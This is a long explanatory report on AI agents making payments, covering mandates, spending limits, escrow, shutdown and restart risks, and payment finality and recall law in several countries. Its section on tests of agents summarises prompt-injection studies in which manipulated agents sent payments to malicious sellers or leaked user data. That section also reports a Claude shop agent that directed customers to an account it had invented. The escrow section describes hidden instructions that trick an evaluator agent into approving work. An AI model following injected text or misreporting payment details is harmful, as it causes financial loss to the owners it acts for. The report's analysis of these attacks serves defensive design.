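Developers can use AP2 mandates to cover x402 payments, which adds an item description and a spending limit that the user has signed. The mandate does not determine how final the transfer is once it is on the blockchain.

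### When a revocation arrives too late

A payment can go through after the owner has revoked the agent's authority, even if every program works correctly. Suppose a bank's system checks an agent's mandate at exactly noon and finds it valid. The owner revokes the mandate 0.2 seconds later, and 0.3 seconds after that the system debits the account without checking the mandate again.

Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, proposes a second check at the moment the system posts the payment. A separate system would approve an exact combination of amount, recipient, payment route and purpose, and issue a permit for it. In Das's example, the permit lasts ten seconds and works once. The proposal is one inventor's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and has no official standing.

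Each permit also records the value of a revocation counter at the time of issue. If an owner's revocation raises the counter from 4 to 5, the final check rejects every permit issued under 4. Without that check, short expiry times would limit the damage, but an agent holding 20 unexpired permits for $500 each could still send up to $10,000 after the owner had revoked its authority.

The final check and the debit have to happen as one indivisible step, because otherwise a revocation could fall between them. Combining them places each payment clearly before or after the revocation, so the bank can tell the owner which payments went through.

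In x402, the gap between checking and settling a payment can also hurt the seller. Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* notes that the first check moves no funds, so a buyer could empty the wallet while the seller prepares the file. Nethereum, a set of programming tools for blockchains, lets sellers settle the payment before they do the work. This protects the seller, but the buyer then pays before receiving anything.

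### Limits that the agent cannot change

A language model may not follow a spending limit written in its instructions. A limit enforced by a bank, card issuer or wallet still applies if someone tricks the model, provided the agent cannot change the limit. For the same reason, US brokers must keep exclusive control of their customers' trading limits.

Useful limits cover more than the size of a payment. An agent that can pay up to $500 at a time and sends one payment a second can spend $30,000 in a minute. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after four payments of $500. Davidovic and Tourpe describe wallet standards that can enforce such totals, restrict how often an agent pays and whom it can pay, and require approval for some transactions.

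*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares the power to sign blockchain transactions to a bearer asset, because whoever has the key controls the money. An owner cannot take back a stolen key, so it is safer to keep the main key elsewhere and give the agent a restricted key that the wallet's program can disable.

A card issuer can create a card number or token that works only at one shop, for example, for up to $250, until tomorrow evening. An attacker who steals it can spend at most $250 at that shop, and the user's main card is unaffected.

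Limits on recipients help most when an agent pays the same few businesses. They fail if someone changes the account number in the approved list. Banks can catch some of these cases by comparing the recipient's name with the name on the account. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer this check before a euro transfer. The check is a soft block, meaning the payer can still continue after a warning, so it only stops an agent's payment if the agent's software halts when the names don't match. Business customers can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk, as a company's payment agent might.

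The system can require a person to approve large or unusual payments, but whether this is realistic depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a day, of which 40 are above $1,000 and 600 are above $100. If each approval takes a minute, reviewing the payments above $1,000 takes 40 minutes a day, while reviewing those above $100 takes ten hours. People who have to approve hundreds of similar payments are also unlikely to read them closely.

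Even careful review delays payments, and Davidovic and Tourpe warn that delaying one payment could leave a firm short of cash or weaken a hedge that depends on it. They also doubt that human review is enough when many errors happen close together. Human review makes more sense as a backup for automatic limits than as a replacement.

### How long a bank may hold a suspicious payment

Since 30 October 2024, a UK bank has been able to delay a sterling payment within the UK until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after receiving the order, which is also the ordinary deadline for getting a domestic payment to the recipient's bank. Most payments arrive much sooner.

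If an agent sends such an order on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its suspicion and until the end of Friday to finish its inquiries. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. It must generally tell the customer about the delay, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges.

A bank's power to hold a payment for an extra four days while it investigates probably applies if a fraudster's hidden text caused an agent to make the payment. It does not apply if the agent misread an honest invoice, because nobody was dishonest. The bank may still refuse a payment that breaches its contract with the customer.

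Other laws allow longer holds in narrower cases. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order a bank to restrict the account of a likely scam victim for 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days each. It is aimed at people who refuse to believe they are being scammed. In the US, a FINRA rule lets brokers hold suspicious withdrawals and trades in the accounts of customers who are 65 or older or who have certain impairments. The hold can last up to 15 business days, or up to 55 with extensions.

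All of these powers depend on an institution that can see the payment and has reason to suspect it. An agent that pays from its own blockchain wallet may not go through any such institution. Even at a bank, a $20,000 payment to a regular supplier may look normal when the company already paid the same invoice the day before.

### Reserving money before paying it

Some payment methods separate the promise of money from the payment itself. When a customer books a hotel, the card issuer can place a hold on $500 of the customer's credit without paying the hotel. The hotel later requests the actual payment, a step called capture, perhaps for only $420. If the customer cancels in time under the hotel's terms, the hotel releases the hold and no payment takes place.

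The delay between reservation and capture gives an agent's owner hours or days to notice a mistake. But the owner cannot rely on it, because the merchant decides when to capture the payment, and many shops do so as soon as they send the goods. A long reservation also ties up money or credit that the owner may need elsewhere.

Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes a similar x402 option, in which the agent authorizes a maximum and the facilitator settles any amount below it. This suits a service that charges by use. However, authorizing a maximum does not necessarily reserve the money, and the buyer has to trust that the final charge reflects actual use.

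Escrow offers stronger protection because a third party or a blockchain program holds the money until an agreed condition is met. In the Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, two agents agree on terms and the buyer's payment goes into escrow. An evaluator then judges the work, and the program either releases the money to the seller or returns it to the buyer. Mao and colleagues explain that ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard, developed from this system. Its proposers pointed to more than $3 million in transactions that agents on the Virtuals platform had made without escrow or verification.

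The weak point in escrow is the evaluator, which is often another agent. A dishonest seller could hide instructions in its work that tell the evaluator to approve it, and escrow would then delay the payment without preventing the loss. Escrow works better when a simple program can test the condition for payment, such as whether a file matches a known fingerprint.

The Machine Payments Protocol, developed by the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, uses escrow for a stream of small purchases. The agent deposits money and signs vouchers as it uses a service. If it deposits $5 and has signed vouchers for 37 cents when its owner stops it, the seller can claim 37 cents and the other $4.63 belongs to the buyer. The owner can stop further payments by preventing the agent from signing more vouchers. Mao and colleagues considered this protocol the most operationally mature of those they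 examined.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Agents often carry out several linked actions, and stopping an agent partway through can leave a company worse off than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose an agent is buying a $20,000 machine in five steps, and its owner stops it after the third.

| Step | Amount | State when the agent stops | Compensating action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
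| 1. Reserve money in the company's budget | $20,000 | Done | Release the reservation |
| 2. Place the order | $20,000 | Done; cancellation costs $1,000 | Cancel the order |
| 3. Pay a deposit | $6,000 | Done | Request a refund |
| 4. Book delivery | $800 | Not started | None needed |
| 5. Pay the balance | $14,000 | Not started | None needed |

If the owner does nothing more, the company has paid $6,000, still owes $14,000 and has no way to get the machine delivered. No single command can undo the first three steps, because they took place in the company's budget, the supplier's order system and a bank. Each completed step needs its own compensating action, which offsets the step's effect without erasing it.

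Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in *Sagas* (1987). The general rule is to compensate for the latest step first and work backwards, but business agreements can require a different order. Here the supplier will not refund the deposit until the company cancels the order, so the company has to undo step two before step three. The supplier keeps its $1,000 fee and returns $5,000, and the company releases the remaining $19,000 of its budget.

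Completing the task may be cheaper than cancelling it. If the agent crashed but the company still wants the machine, a person can book the delivery and pay the balance. If the agent ordered the wrong machine, paying $1,000 to cancel is probably better. To decide, the owner needs a reliable record of the completed steps, stored outside the agent's memory.

The shutdown also has to leave staff a way to cancel orders and receive refunds, which they may lose if it disables every password and connection at once. A sensible design blocks new purchases but keeps a separate route for cancellations. The agent's developer can also reduce the problem by putting the steps that are hardest to reverse as late as possible, for instance by confirming delivery before paying the deposit.

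### Paying twice after a restart

Restarting an agent can be as risky as stopping it, because it may repeat a payment. Suppose an agent orders a bank to pay a supplier $20,000 and crashes before the bank's confirmation arrives. When it restarts, its records still list the invoice as unpaid, so it sends the order again and the supplier receives $40,000. Both orders are valid, and a limit of $25,000 per payment would not block either one.

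To avoid paying twice, the agent's software usually creates a unique request identifier for each payment and saves it before first contacting the bank. After a restart, it sends the same identifier again, and the bank returns the result of the earlier request instead of making a second payment.

The agent has to store the identifier where a crash won't erase it. If it generates a new one after restarting, the bank treats the retry as a new payment. The same mistake can cause a double payment in x402, because the one-time number only prevents someone from submitting the same signed transfer twice, and a restarted agent may sign a new transfer with a new number.

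A company can avoid this by basing the identifier on something stable, such as the supplier's number and the invoice number. Das would include the whole instruction in the check, so that an agent cannot evade it by changing an arbitrary label. Details such as number format then matter, because software has to treat $150 and $150.00 as the same amount. Two genuine payments of $150 need different invoice numbers.

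The bank's own system can crash too. If it crashes after sending the money but before recording the payment, a retry may send the money again. If it records the payment as complete but crashes before sending the money, the money may never leave. Das suggests recording the request as pending, sending the money, and then marking the request as posted. A retry then finds the pending record, so the system can investigate before it sends anything.

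### Tests of agents under pressure

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants tried to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their instructions in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 30, including some that caused prohibited financial actions. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

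Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested purchases more directly in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. Customers' agents chose among businesses, some of which tried to manipulate them. Under prompt injection, agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test, but owners cannot assume that a model that resisted one set of attacks will resist others.

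*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on a shopping agent that used AP2 and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simple planted text could push a chosen product up the agent's rankings, and other prompts extracted the user's private data. These attacks influenced the agent before anyone would check a signature, so the attackers did not need to forge one.

All of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so their success rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The tests still show that a mandate naming one shop would have blocked the payments to the malicious business in Microsoft's market, while a mandate allowing any shop with prices below $200 would not have.

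Agents can also make bad deals without an attack. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. It sold some items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. The shop's owner had authorized it to set prices, so the discounts would have passed a check of its authority.

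### What a valid mandate cannot show

A valid mandate shows that the user approved certain limits and that the purchase stayed within them, but not that the purchase was what the user wanted. Someone who needs shoes for a wedding on Saturday might approve a mandate for gold sneakers at up to $200. If the shoes arrive ten days later, they are no use for the wedding, even though every signature and amount is correct.

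The shopping agent also writes the mandate that it asks the user to approve. If the agent misunderstood the request or a web page misled it, the draft may already contain the mistake. The user can catch the mistake on the separate approval screen, but only by reading what the screen shows. At Citigroup, a professional trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings after seeing the first 18. A shopper who approves several mandates a day may be no more careful.

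Even a precise mandate may leave the agent with too much choice. Bansal and colleagues found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. Such a purchase can meet every condition of the mandate even when a better product is available at the same price. Das notes that in business payments, an agent allowed to pay approved suppliers can still choose the wrong supplier or invoice total.

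AP2's documentation presents mandates as evidence for disputes and as a limit on the worst possible loss. In the shoe example, the user can lose $200 on one purchase but not the card's whole balance. Who bears that loss depends on consumer law, the shop's terms and the card network's rules.

Users could reduce the remaining uncertainty with narrower mandates that specify the exact product, seller, price and delivery date. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that these limits would make agents much less useful. They also expected people to move to open-ended conversations with agents and become less sure of what they have agreed to. If a user asks for "the best deal on a laptop", the agent has to decide what "best" means, and checking the amount or recipient cannot show whether it decided well.

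## When can a bank payment no longer be recalled?

Mandates and spending limits protect an agent's owner only until the bank acts on the agent's instruction. After that, payment law determines whether the owner can withdraw the payment, and the cut-off varies by country. In the US, a company can generally cancel until its bank carries out the order. In the EU and the UK, the right to cancel usually ends as soon as the bank receives the order.

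### Why completed payments have to stand

Banks quickly pay out the money they receive. If a court could cancel a completed transfer because the sending bank later failed, the receiving bank would have to return money it might already have paid to someone else.

The danger is greatest when banks net their payments. Suppose that in one day Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, B owes Bank C $90 million, and C owes A $80 million. After netting, A pays $20 million, and B and C receive $10 million each. Then A fails, and its liquidator has all payments to and from A removed from the calculation. Only B's debt to C is left, so B, which expected to receive $10 million, has to find $90 million. If it can't, C may fail as well.

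Some countries' bankruptcy laws once included a "zero-hour rule", under which a bank's bankruptcy took effect from the midnight before the court's order. This could invalidate payments the bank had made that morning.

The best-known case of a bank failing partway through its payments is that of Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne that traded heavily in currencies. German regulators closed it on 26 June 1974, after the country's interbank payment system had shut for the day. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche Marks and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. Herstatt's bank in New York stopped paying dollars out of Herstatt's account. Other banks then held back payments until they were sure of being paid, and transfers through New York's main interbank system fell by an estimated 60% over three days.

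The banks that had paid Herstatt could not take back their marks because the payments were final. But a right to take them back would have moved the loss to whoever Herstatt had since paid with the money. A better solution was to link the two transfers in a trade, so that either both currencies move or neither does. An institution called CLS has settled many currency trades this way since 2002.

Central banks and securities regulators set out the international standard in their *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012). Under Principle 8, payment and settlement systems should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day a payment is due, and preferably during the day or in real time. Each system should define when settlement becomes final and when a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled payment. The principles are not law in themselves, so national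 authorities have to apply them.

All this is a disadvantage for the owner of a faulty agent, because a bank that receives a mistaken $20,000 payment can rely on it as much as on any other.

### Cancelling an order under US law

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted, covers most bank transfers between businesses. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* is New York's version of section 4A-211, the section on cancellation.

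The first limit on recalling a payment is acceptance by the payer's bank. The bank accepts an order by carrying it out, which means sending its own payment order to the next bank. Until then, the payer can cancel if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on it, though the rule doesn't specify a length of time.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders a $20,000 payment at 10:00, and the bank plans to send it at 10:15. Staff who cancel it through the bank's payment website at 10:05 should succeed. An email to their usual contact at 10:14 would probably be too late, even though the bank has not yet sent the money. If the bank is automated and carries out the order within two seconds, staff have no realistic chance to cancel it.

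A company may give notice of a cancellation orally, electronically or in writing. But if it has agreed on a security procedure with the bank, such as a code from an authorized device, the cancellation has to pass that procedure unless the bank agrees to cancel without it. This is another reason not to disable every credential when an agent goes wrong, since the company may need one to cancel the payment.

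A payment order remains in force after the agent that sent it stops running. Even a human sender's death does not cancel the order unless the bank knows about the death and has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order.

An order that the bank neither accepts nor rejects lapses at the close of the fifth business day after it was due. The bank could still accept an order due on Monday as late as the following Monday evening. An agent that assumes an unanswered order has failed and sends a new one on Wednesday may pay twice.

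Once the payer's bank has accepted the order, the payer can cancel it only with the bank's agreement, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without it. For example, the rules of the automated clearing house, a US network for batch payments such as payroll, let senders reverse certain errors within five banking days. If the bank agrees to cancel, it must also cancel the order it has already sent to carry out the payment. A company might still stop an international payment this way if the payment is waiting overnight at an intermediary bank.

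If a bank agrees to cancel a payment at this stage, the payer must cover the bank's resulting losses and expenses, including lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails. The parties or the system's rules can provide otherwise.

### Which agent errors qualify

The limits are strictest once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, which it usually does by receiving the money. The order can then be cancelled only if it was unauthorized or resulted from one of three mistakes by a sender: a duplicate, a payment to someone who was not entitled to it, or a payment of more than the recipient was entitled to. A payment system's rules cannot add other grounds for cancellation.

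| Agent's error | Does it qualify? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a $20,000 invoice twice | Yes, the second payment | Duplicate |
| Pays another company with a similar name | Yes | The recipient was owed nothing |
| Pays $200,000 on a $20,000 invoice | Yes, the extra $180,000 | Excess amount |
| Orders and pays for $20,000 of parts that nobody wanted | No | The supplier was owed the money |

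The last error, an unwanted purchase, is the most characteristic of an agent with broad discretion. A conventional payment program can duplicate an invoice or misread an amount, but it doesn't decide to buy parts. Here the agent sent the right amount to the right account under a real contract. The test is whether the recipient was entitled to the money, so the company's regret makes no difference.

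The company might argue that its agent had no authority to order the parts, so there was no contract and the supplier was not entitled to payment. That could put the error on the list. But the company would first have to win a dispute over the purchase, probably against a supplier that has already shipped the goods. A bank is unlikely to settle that dispute before deciding whether to return the money.

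A company usually cannot claim that a payment made by its automated agent was unauthorized. If the company connected the agent to its account and the agent used valid credentials, the payment order will probably count as the company's own, even if the agent made a bad decision.

Even for an error that qualifies, the recipient's bank must agree to the cancellation, unless the payment system's rules allow it without the bank's consent. The bank has good reason to hesitate, because if it cancels a $20,000 payment after its customer has spent the money, it can recover from that customer only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows.

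### Fedwire and FedNow

Many large US payments go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve Banks run and which settles each payment individually. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, a Reserve Bank pays the receiving bank when it credits that bank's account or sends that bank the payment order, whichever happens first. The credit is "final and irrevocable when made".

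This payment normally also counts as acceptance by the recipient's bank. So when the manufacturer's bank sends the $20,000 over Fedwire, the manufacturer moves quickly, perhaps within seconds, from the most generous cancellation rule to the strictest.

Fedwire does not normally take orders for a later day, so a company that wants a waiting period has to arrange it with its own bank. For example, it could instruct the bank to hold an agent's payments above $10,000 until the next morning. Staff could then cancel them overnight if they gave the bank enough notice.

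FedNow, which the Federal Reserve launched in 2023, offers instant payments at any hour. Its credits between banks are final in the same way, and the recipient's bank must make the money available immediately after accepting a payment.

An important exception applies when the recipient's bank has reasonable cause to believe that its customer is not entitled or permitted to receive the money. The Federal Reserve gives suspected fraud and possible sanctions violations as examples. The bank can then tell its Reserve Bank that it needs more time. If it does, it has not accepted the payment, even though it has received the full amount.

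During that delay, the transfer between the banks is final, but the recipient's bank can still decline to pay its customer. An owner whose agent has paid a fraudster should therefore alert the recipient's bank as well as their own. The wording might also cover an accidental duplicate, since the recipient is not entitled to that money either. But the recipient's bank would have to learn of the mistake almost immediately, because it normally accepts a payment as soon as it receives it.

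### What EU law protects

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (1998) addresses the danger of unwinding. It protects orders that participants, mostly banks, send into systems that a member state has formally designated. Separate rules cover a company's instruction to its own bank.

Article 3 makes orders in a designated system binding even when a participant becomes insolvent, provided the orders entered the system before the insolvency proceedings opened. It also prohibits undoing the netting. If a court opens proceedings against a bank at noon, a payment order from the bank that entered the system at 11:59 is still binding. An order that entered at 12:05 and was carried out the same day is binding only if the system's operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known about the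 proceedings when the order became irrevocable.

Under Article 5, neither a participant nor a third party can revoke an order after the point set by the system's rules. A bank's liquidator therefore cannot withdraw a payment after that point, nor can a customer who discovers that an agent made a mistake.

Recital 13, in the directive's introductory text, preserves claims between the payer and the recipient, for example after fraud or a technical error. If the manufacturer's agent pays a €20,000 invoice twice, the manufacturer can use any rights it has under national law to reclaim the second payment. The supplier would return the money in a new payment, and the original transfer between the banks would stand. This protects the other banks without letting the supplier keep money it wasn't owed, but the manufacturer bears the cost and delay of recovering it.

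### A proposal for the whole EU

A directive must be written into each country's law, and the results have differed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality* (2025) says that member states disagree about exactly when an order becomes irrevocable and safe from insolvency proceedings. A regulation would apply directly in all 27 EU countries.

The case for change is not overwhelming. The Commission's own 2023 review concluded that the directive worked well and needed no major overhaul. Some respondents to its 2025 consultation agreed, but wanted clarification about distributed ledgers (shared records such as blockchains). Others wanted a regulation because national differences make cross-border settlement more expensive and uncertain.

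Each system would still set its own timings, but under common principles:

- **Entry** would take account of when the system receives and registers an order.
- **Irrevocability** would take account of when the system has confirmed the order and can no longer reverse its processing.
- **Final settlement** would occur when the parties have discharged their obligations unconditionally and irrevocably, as the system's rules define it.

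The European Commission considered requiring every type of system to use the same moments, but its impact assessment found that this would make systems less efficient and would be costly to apply to distributed ledgers.

Systems that use distributed ledgers would need "mechanisms guaranteeing deterministic and legally enforceable finality moments". This is difficult on blockchains where the chance of a reversal keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The proposal lets EU regulators draft technical standards for such ledgers, including rules on how irrevocability coincides with when the network's agreement becomes final.

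A system could perhaps declare a transfer final after a set number of further blocks. If the network later replaced those blocks, the transfer would be legally final but no longer on the ledger. The operator would need a way to correct the ledger, which a public blockchain may not provide.

The new rules would probably have little effect on an agent that buys data with a stablecoin on a public blockchain. They cover designated systems, and an operator must apply for designation and take responsibility for compliance. A blockchain does not become a designated system just because agents use it for payments.

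The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Banks and financial markets*. Giovanni Crosetto, an Italian conservative, leads Parliament's work on the text. LexBlog's *European Parliament ECON Committee publishes draft reports on MISP package* (2026) covered his draft report in June, and MLex's *EU settlement-finality overhaul amendments unveiled by European Parliament* (2026) reported in August that Parliament had published lawmakers' amendments.

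The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced agreement on key elements of the wider package of financial reforms on 9 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, the governments still had to finalize their position, and negotiations could start only once Parliament had agreed its own.

Disputes over other parts of the EU package could delay the finality rules, because the Commission wants to keep the package together. According to Mondaq's *EU Market Integration And Supervision Package*, the industry has received the finality rules well, subject to technical comments, and the disputes are about moving powers from national regulators to ESMA. The Commission originally expected to complete the legislation in 2027 or 2028, with full operation in 2029.

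### Ten seconds in the EU, and the UK's rules

Payers lose the right to revoke a payment order much earlier under the EU's current payment services law than under US law. A customer generally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, even if the bank has not yet acted on it. If the payment is scheduled for a later date, the customer can revoke it until the end of the business day before that date. After either deadline, the customer needs the bank's agreement. Businesses can agree on different terms with their banks, so a company that uses agents could try to negotiate a longer period.

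EU lawmakers are about to replace this law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote, but most of the new rules would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

An instant payment in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour on any day. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such payments since October 2025. If an agent submits many payments in one file, the ten seconds for each payment start when the bank separates it from the file.

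An agent that sends one €500 payment a second could send ten, worth €5,000 in total, in the ten seconds before the first has to arrive. No person can review a payment in that time, so the bank has to rely on automated checks and refuse any payment that fails them. Banks must also let customers set a maximum for instant payments, either per transaction or per day. This limit helps protect an agent's owner if the agent cannot change it.

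Few suppliers need a routine invoice paid within ten seconds, so an owner can schedule these payments for the next day. This leaves time to cancel without making completed payments any less certain for the recipient. The owner can keep instant payment for urgent invoices, where it lets a supplier release goods as soon as the money arrives.

The UK kept the EU's approach in its own law after Brexit. Regulations from 1999 protect orders in designated systems against insolvency, and a payer generally cannot withdraw an order once the bank has received it. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ten-second law, though most transfers through Faster Payments, its system for everyday bank payments, arrive within seconds.

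A payer may be unable to recall a payment even before it settles. If an agent sends £2,000 by Faster Payments on a Saturday night, the recipient can spend it within seconds, but the banks normally wait until Monday to settle the net amounts they owe each other. The payer has no right to withdraw the payment during that time, even though it remains unsettled for more than a day.

| Payment | When the payer normally loses the right to withdraw | When the transfer between banks is final |
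| --- | --- | --- |
| Fedwire or FedNow | When the payer's bank carries out the order | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the order |
| Euro instant payment | When the payer's bank receives the order | At the moment set in the payment system's rules |
| UK Faster Payments | When the payer's bank receives the order | When the banks settle their net debts |
| CHAPS, the UK's large-value system | When the payer's bank receives the order | When the Bank of England moves the money between the banks' accounts |

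If a UK bank uses its power to delay a suspicious payment and learns from the owner that a fraudster tricked the agent, the bank and the owner can agree to cancel the order. The owner has no right to demand this, but a bank that already suspects fraud has little reason to refuse.

### Could a court or regulator order a payment system to stop?

Under Article 4A, a US court with proper cause can forbid a person from sending a payment order, the payer's bank from carrying it out, or the recipient's bank from releasing the money. It cannot otherwise interfere with the transfer, so it cannot block the payment at an intermediary bank. If the money has already arrived, a court may be able to freeze it in the recipient's account, because a final Fedwire credit does not prevent legal claims on the funds.

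A Federal Reserve Bank may also reject a Fedwire order "for any reason", according to the regulation's text on eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal rules. In principle, it could reject orders from a bank whose agents were sending faulty payments. But it receives the order from the bank, and an ordinary payment order doesn't reliably show whether an AI agent started it.

In the UK, the Banking Act 2009 allows the Bank of England to direct the operator of a recognized payment system to take or avoid specified actions, which could presumably include temporarily refusing new orders. EU authorities can suspend a failing bank's payments. If the suspension is part of winding up or reorganizing the bank, the finality directive treats it like insolvency proceedings, so orders already in the system remain binding. None of these powers was designed for a faulty AI model at a healthy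 bank.

If a whole payment system were stopped, transfers that had already settled would stand. Banks could hold orders that had not yet entered the system, or send them through another one. Orders that had become irrevocable but had not settled would normally have to wait until the system restarted. Until then, the sender could not take back the money and the recipient could not use it.

A technical failure stopped the Bank of England's settlement system for about nine hours on 20 October 2014, delaying many house purchases. The failure did not undo payments that had already settled, and the Bank kept the system open late to clear the backlog. Reopening after a stop caused by malfunctioning agents would be harder, because faulty orders could be waiting alongside genuine ones.

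A long stop could also recreate the problem that Herstatt's counterparties faced. Suppose a bank has paid €50 million for dollars in a trade that does not go through CLS, and the dollar system stops before the other side pays. Without those dollars, the bank may be unable to make its own dollar payments that afternoon. If other banks fear the same outcome, they may hold back payments in systems that are still working.

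Stopping payments at the payer's bank does much less damage. The bank can hold the orders from one customer's agent while everyone else's payments continue, and the customer can decide which of the held orders to cancel. The bank and the customer both need an exact list of the orders that the bank has already released. If the customer wrongly assumes that the bank held an order and pays the invoice again by hand, the stop will have caused a duplicate payment.

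## What can be recovered after settlement, and who bears the loss?

Recovering a final payment takes a second transfer, which somebody has to fund. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has paid a $20,000 invoice twice. A regular supplier will probably return the extra money or deduct it from the next bill. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer has to claim the money alongside the other creditors, and if they are paid ten cents on the dollar, the manufacturer gets back $2,000. If the payee was a fraudster who has emptied the account, the manufacturer has a strong legal claim but can't find the fraudster to collect on it.

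Some payment systems require a bank to refund the payer first and then try to recover the money. These refunds cover only certain errors and frauds, so the payer's chances of a refund depend heavily on how the agent paid.

### The main routes

| Route | Who decides | Usual time limit | Grounds | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card chargeback | The card issuer, then the network if the shop contests it | About 120 days | Fraud, non-delivery, faulty goods, wrong or duplicate charges | The shop, or its bank if the shop has failed |
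| US clearing house reversal | The sender and its bank | Five banking days | Duplicate, wrong recipient, wrong amount or date | The recipient |
| Recall of a euro instant payment | The recipient's bank, usually after asking its customer | Ten business days for duplicates and technical faults; 13 months for fraud | Duplicate, technical fault or fraud | The recipient |
| Refund of an unauthorized payment | The payer's bank | US: 60 days after the statement; EU and UK: 13 months | The payer did not authorize the payment | The payer's bank, at least at first |
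| UK fraud reimbursement | The payer's bank | 13 months | A fraudster deceived the payer | The two banks, half each |
| Lawsuit for restitution | A judge | Usually six years in New York and England | The recipient has no right to keep a mistaken payment | The recipient |

A chargeback starts when a cardholder complains to the card issuer. The issuer credits the cardholder and claims the money from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the claim with evidence such as proof of delivery, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. The shop's bank normally has to pay even if the shop has closed, so the cardholder's refund does not depend on the shop being solvent.

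If an agent buys sneakers that never arrive, the user should be able to get the money back through a chargeback. But if the agent ordered the wrong size, the shop has delivered what was ordered, and the user has no proper ground for a dispute. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide to US rules, warns that some users will dispute the charge anyway. US credit card law lets consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, so a user who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to claim one of these grounds. If the claim succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, and a shop with too many chargebacks can lose its ability to take cards.

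Consumers in the EU and the UK often have an easier remedy. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, even if they just chose the wrong size or got a bad deal, and the shop must refund them once they return the goods. The right to cancel does not cover flights, hotel bookings for set dates or custom-made goods, and buyers who agree to an immediate download usually lose it. The US has no general equivalent for online shopping.

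Bank transfers offer less recourse. A US company whose payroll agent pays 300 employees twice can send reversals through the clearing house, but each reversal has to take the money back from an employee's account and may fail if the account is empty or closed.

A recall of an instant payment is only a request. The recipient's bank normally asks its customer for the money back, and if the customer refuses, the payer has to sue. If an agent enters the wrong account number, a UK bank that paid that account has carried out the order correctly and owes no refund. It must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money and, if those fail, give the payer, on written request, the information it has that would help with a legal claim.

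The UK has gone furthest in making banks pay for fraud. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses up to £85,000 per claim when a fraudster tricks them into sending a domestic bank transfer. The rule is designed for cases in which the customer is deceived, so it isn't clear whether it applies when hidden text on a web page causes an agent to pay a fraudster without the customer's involvement. A payment that an agent sends by mistake, with no fraud involved, does not qualify.

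### Citibank and Revlon

In August 2020, Citibank accidentally paid $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank found the mistake the next morning and knew who had the money, so its attempt to recover it shows how restitution works in unusually favourable conditions. This account is based on the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, while diverting the principal to an internal account. Staff had to fill in three fields to divert the principal but filled in only one, and all three approvers believed that this was enough. The software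 displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but not the amount, and the employee who saw it clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave.

Citibank paid the principal with its own money and began asking for it back at about 2:25 p.m. the next day. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million, but ten managers acting for another 126 lenders refused to return about $500 million. Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender that had just received the full $10 million it was owed could otherwise have sold its share of the loan for only $2 million to $3 million.

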